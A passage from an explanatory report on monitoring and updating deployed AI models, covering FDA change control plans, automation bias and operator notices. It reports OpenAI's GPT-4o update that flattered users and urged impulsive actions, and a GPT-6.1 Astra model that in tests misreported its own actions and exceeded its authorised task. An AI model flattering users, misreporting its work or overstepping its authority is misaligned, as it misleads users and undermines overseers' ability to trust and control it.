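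Some outcomes become known only later and are recorded by somebody else. The MASAI researchers could count missed cancers because they followed the women for two years after screening. The clinic could ask pharmacists to report any prescription that a patient doesn't recognise. It could also slip recordings with known transcripts into the daily work, which would show whether doctors notice an invented sentence before signing.

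A model can change even when its operator does nothing. According to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*, many medical products use another company's model, and that company may update it after the product is on sale. The operator should log the model version behind every answer, regularly rerun a fixed set of test cases, and treat an unexplained change in the results as a reason to stop using the model.

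The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The agency acknowledges that some users may not be able to recognise wrong answers. If monitoring relies on those users to report errors, it will miss the wrong answers they believed. More reliance on monitoring therefore makes sense only if someone also audits cases nobody has complained about.

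### Updates that a regulator approves in advance

The last women joined MASAI in 2022, and the interval cancer results appeared in 2026. Developers may update a product several times in that time, and a regulator can't demand a new trial for every update. US law lets FDA approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current written guidance, and FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025) is the transcript of a public webinar in which FDA officials explain these plans.

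A plan has three parts. The first lists each change the manufacturer intends to make. The second explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and what results the update has to achieve. The third assesses the risks of each change and of all the changes together. The manufacturer can then make a listed change without another application, provided it follows the plan and the new version passes the agreed tests. Plans are optional, but a manufacturer that has no plan, or wants to make a change outside its plan, has to work out whether the change needs a new application.

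In the FDA's example, an imaging system highlights possible cancers in real time. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model for speed as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. The retrained model processes images 20 percent faster and performs as well as before, so the manufacturer may release it. The plan doesn't cover using the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, so the manufacturer has to apply again for that change.

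The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each changed version with the original, unchanged version. This prevents a slow decline that could go unnoticed if each version were compared only with the one before it. If each of three updates raised the error rate by 20 percent, the last version would make 73 percent more errors than the original (1.2³ = 1.73), even though every update was within a 20 percent margin.

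But the example still relies on averages. A hospital that wants to know which cancers the retrained model misses and the earlier version caught should ask the manufacturer to run both versions on the same images and list those cancers.

### How OpenAI released and withdrew a GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users, passed through several of these stages. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The company began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

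OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much attention to short-term feedback. The fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

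Before release, results on the standard tests of skill and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. No release test measured flattery, although OpenAI's written principles discourage it and its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

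Some of the experts who tried the model by hand warned that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style, and none of them listed flattery as a specific concern. OpenAI chose to go with the good results over these impressions, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, and flattery tends to make people like an answer more. Part of the training had rewarded the same kind of approval, so the test had the same flaw as the training. The update could also do harm that a rating after one conversation would not capture. OpenAI says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. An operator should therefore judge a release by at least one measure that the developers did not train the model to improve.

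OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its test results are good, and to test for flattery before release. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little. Users who had learned what to expect from GPT-4o had no notice that its behaviour towards them might change.

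The withdrawal went quickly because the previous version was still available and OpenAI controlled every copy in use. Restoring the old model didn't undo anything people had already done on the new model's advice, and neither account includes an estimate of how many people acted on it.

### A release stopped beforehand

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped another update before release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in internal tests the model did not always describe its own actions accurately and sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests. Free Press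 Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says the original Wall Street Journal report did not name them.

The new model was also better in some ways, such as being less likely to give up when a task became hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between this persistence and keeping the model from doing unsafe or unauthorised things. That is plausible, since a model that keeps trying has more chances to overstep its limits. A single score for completed tasks would have risen with the persistence and might not have shown the overstepping.

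In the GPT-4o case, the tests looked good and only people's impressions were bad. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the tests gave bad results, which OpenAI compared with the previous model's. This suggests that the company now lets behaviour block a release. It doesn't show that OpenAI would now block one on a tester's hunch alone, which was the harder decision it faced in 2025. The evidence comes from OpenAI's account to the press, so outsiders can't check how large the difference between the two models was.

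### When people's knowledge of the errors goes out of date

The same update can help one team and harm another, depending on how well people know where the model makes errors. In Bansal and colleagues' game with the assistant Marvin, players earned less after an update that made Marvin more accurate but changed where it made errors. Players gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for having the answer computed, so accepting one wrong answer wiped out the gain from four right ones.

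Suppose Marvin is wrong on a recognisable fifth of the objects, such as the blue squares. A player who knows this accepts its answers on the rest and earns 3.2 cents a round on average (0.8 × 4). Marvin then improves from 80 to 85 percent, but all its errors move to objects that she trusts. Until she notices, she accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones in every 100 rounds, and her average falls to

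(65 × 4 − 15 × 16) / 100 = 0.2 cents a round.

If the errors had instead shrunk to the small blue squares, she would still have earned 3.2 cents without learning about the change, and 3.4 cents once she had learned it. Bansal and colleagues also found that people learn a model's errors more easily when the errors are not random and a few features define them. A large neural network's errors seldom follow such a simple pattern, so real operators may take much longer to adjust than the players did.

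### Explanations, over-reliance and lost skill

Explaining a model's answers doesn't necessarily help people catch its errors. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), with people who judged reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test, helped by an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice whether it was right or wrong. People and the system together did no better with explanations than when the system showed only its answer and its confidence. Before counting explanations as a safeguard, an operator should therefore test whether they help staff reject wrong answers.

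A person who reviews a model's answers is not an independent check on them, because people tend to follow a machine's wrong advice. Researchers call this automation bias, and experience gives only partial protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were right, but only 46 percent when they were wrong. For the least experienced, the share fell from 80 to 20 percent. The experiment included many deliberate errors, so it doesn't show how often radiologists go wrong in practice.

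People may also lose the skill they need to act as that check. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall. If the loss is real, doctors who return to the old method will not perform as well as they did before.

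New staff may never gain the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a later quiz, and the others averaged 67 percent. The study covered only one short task, but it suggests that an operator who wants people to catch the model's errors should have them do some of the work unaided and test them from time to time.

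### What operators should know at a changeover

A notice that the new model is "more accurate" can do harm, because it encourages people to trust the model more everywhere, including where it has got worse. People need to know where their old habits no longer work. The plant's notice to its control room might read:

> From Monday, the model will filter your alarms in place of the old rules, and you will get fewer false alarms. In testing, it missed some real faults on the cooling pumps that the old rules caught, so check those pumps on every round until further notice. We have not tested it during a plant restart, so we will keep using the old rules then. If you think the model has missed a fault, call the shift engineer, who can switch back to the old rules at once.

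The warning covers all the cooling pumps, even if the model errs on only some of their alarms. This means a few extra checks, but staff can remember one warning more easily than a list of 200 separate alarms. If the model makes a new kind of error, the notice should include an example. Doctors at the clinic need to see a fluent sentence that the model invented, next to the silent stretch of recording where it did so, because years of reading the typists' work will have taught them to look for gaps and misheard words.

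FDA recommends that the information supplied with a device describe each change made under an approved plan, the device's current performance, and how users will hear about changes. OpenAI has likewise promised to explain known limitations when it announces updates to ChatGPT. Both would help, but users still wouldn't know which of their own cases the new version will get wrong that the old one got right. To tell them, the operator has to turn the results of the case-by-case comparison into practical advice.

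Staff will probably learn more from practice than from a notice. The players in Bansal and colleagues' game learned Marvin's errors because they saw the result of every decision. Before the changeover, the plant could show its staff 50 past alarms with the model's answers, including some of the new errors, and tell them after each one whether the model was right. In normal work they would find out only when someone inspected the equipment, which would seldom happen after the model dismissed an alarm.
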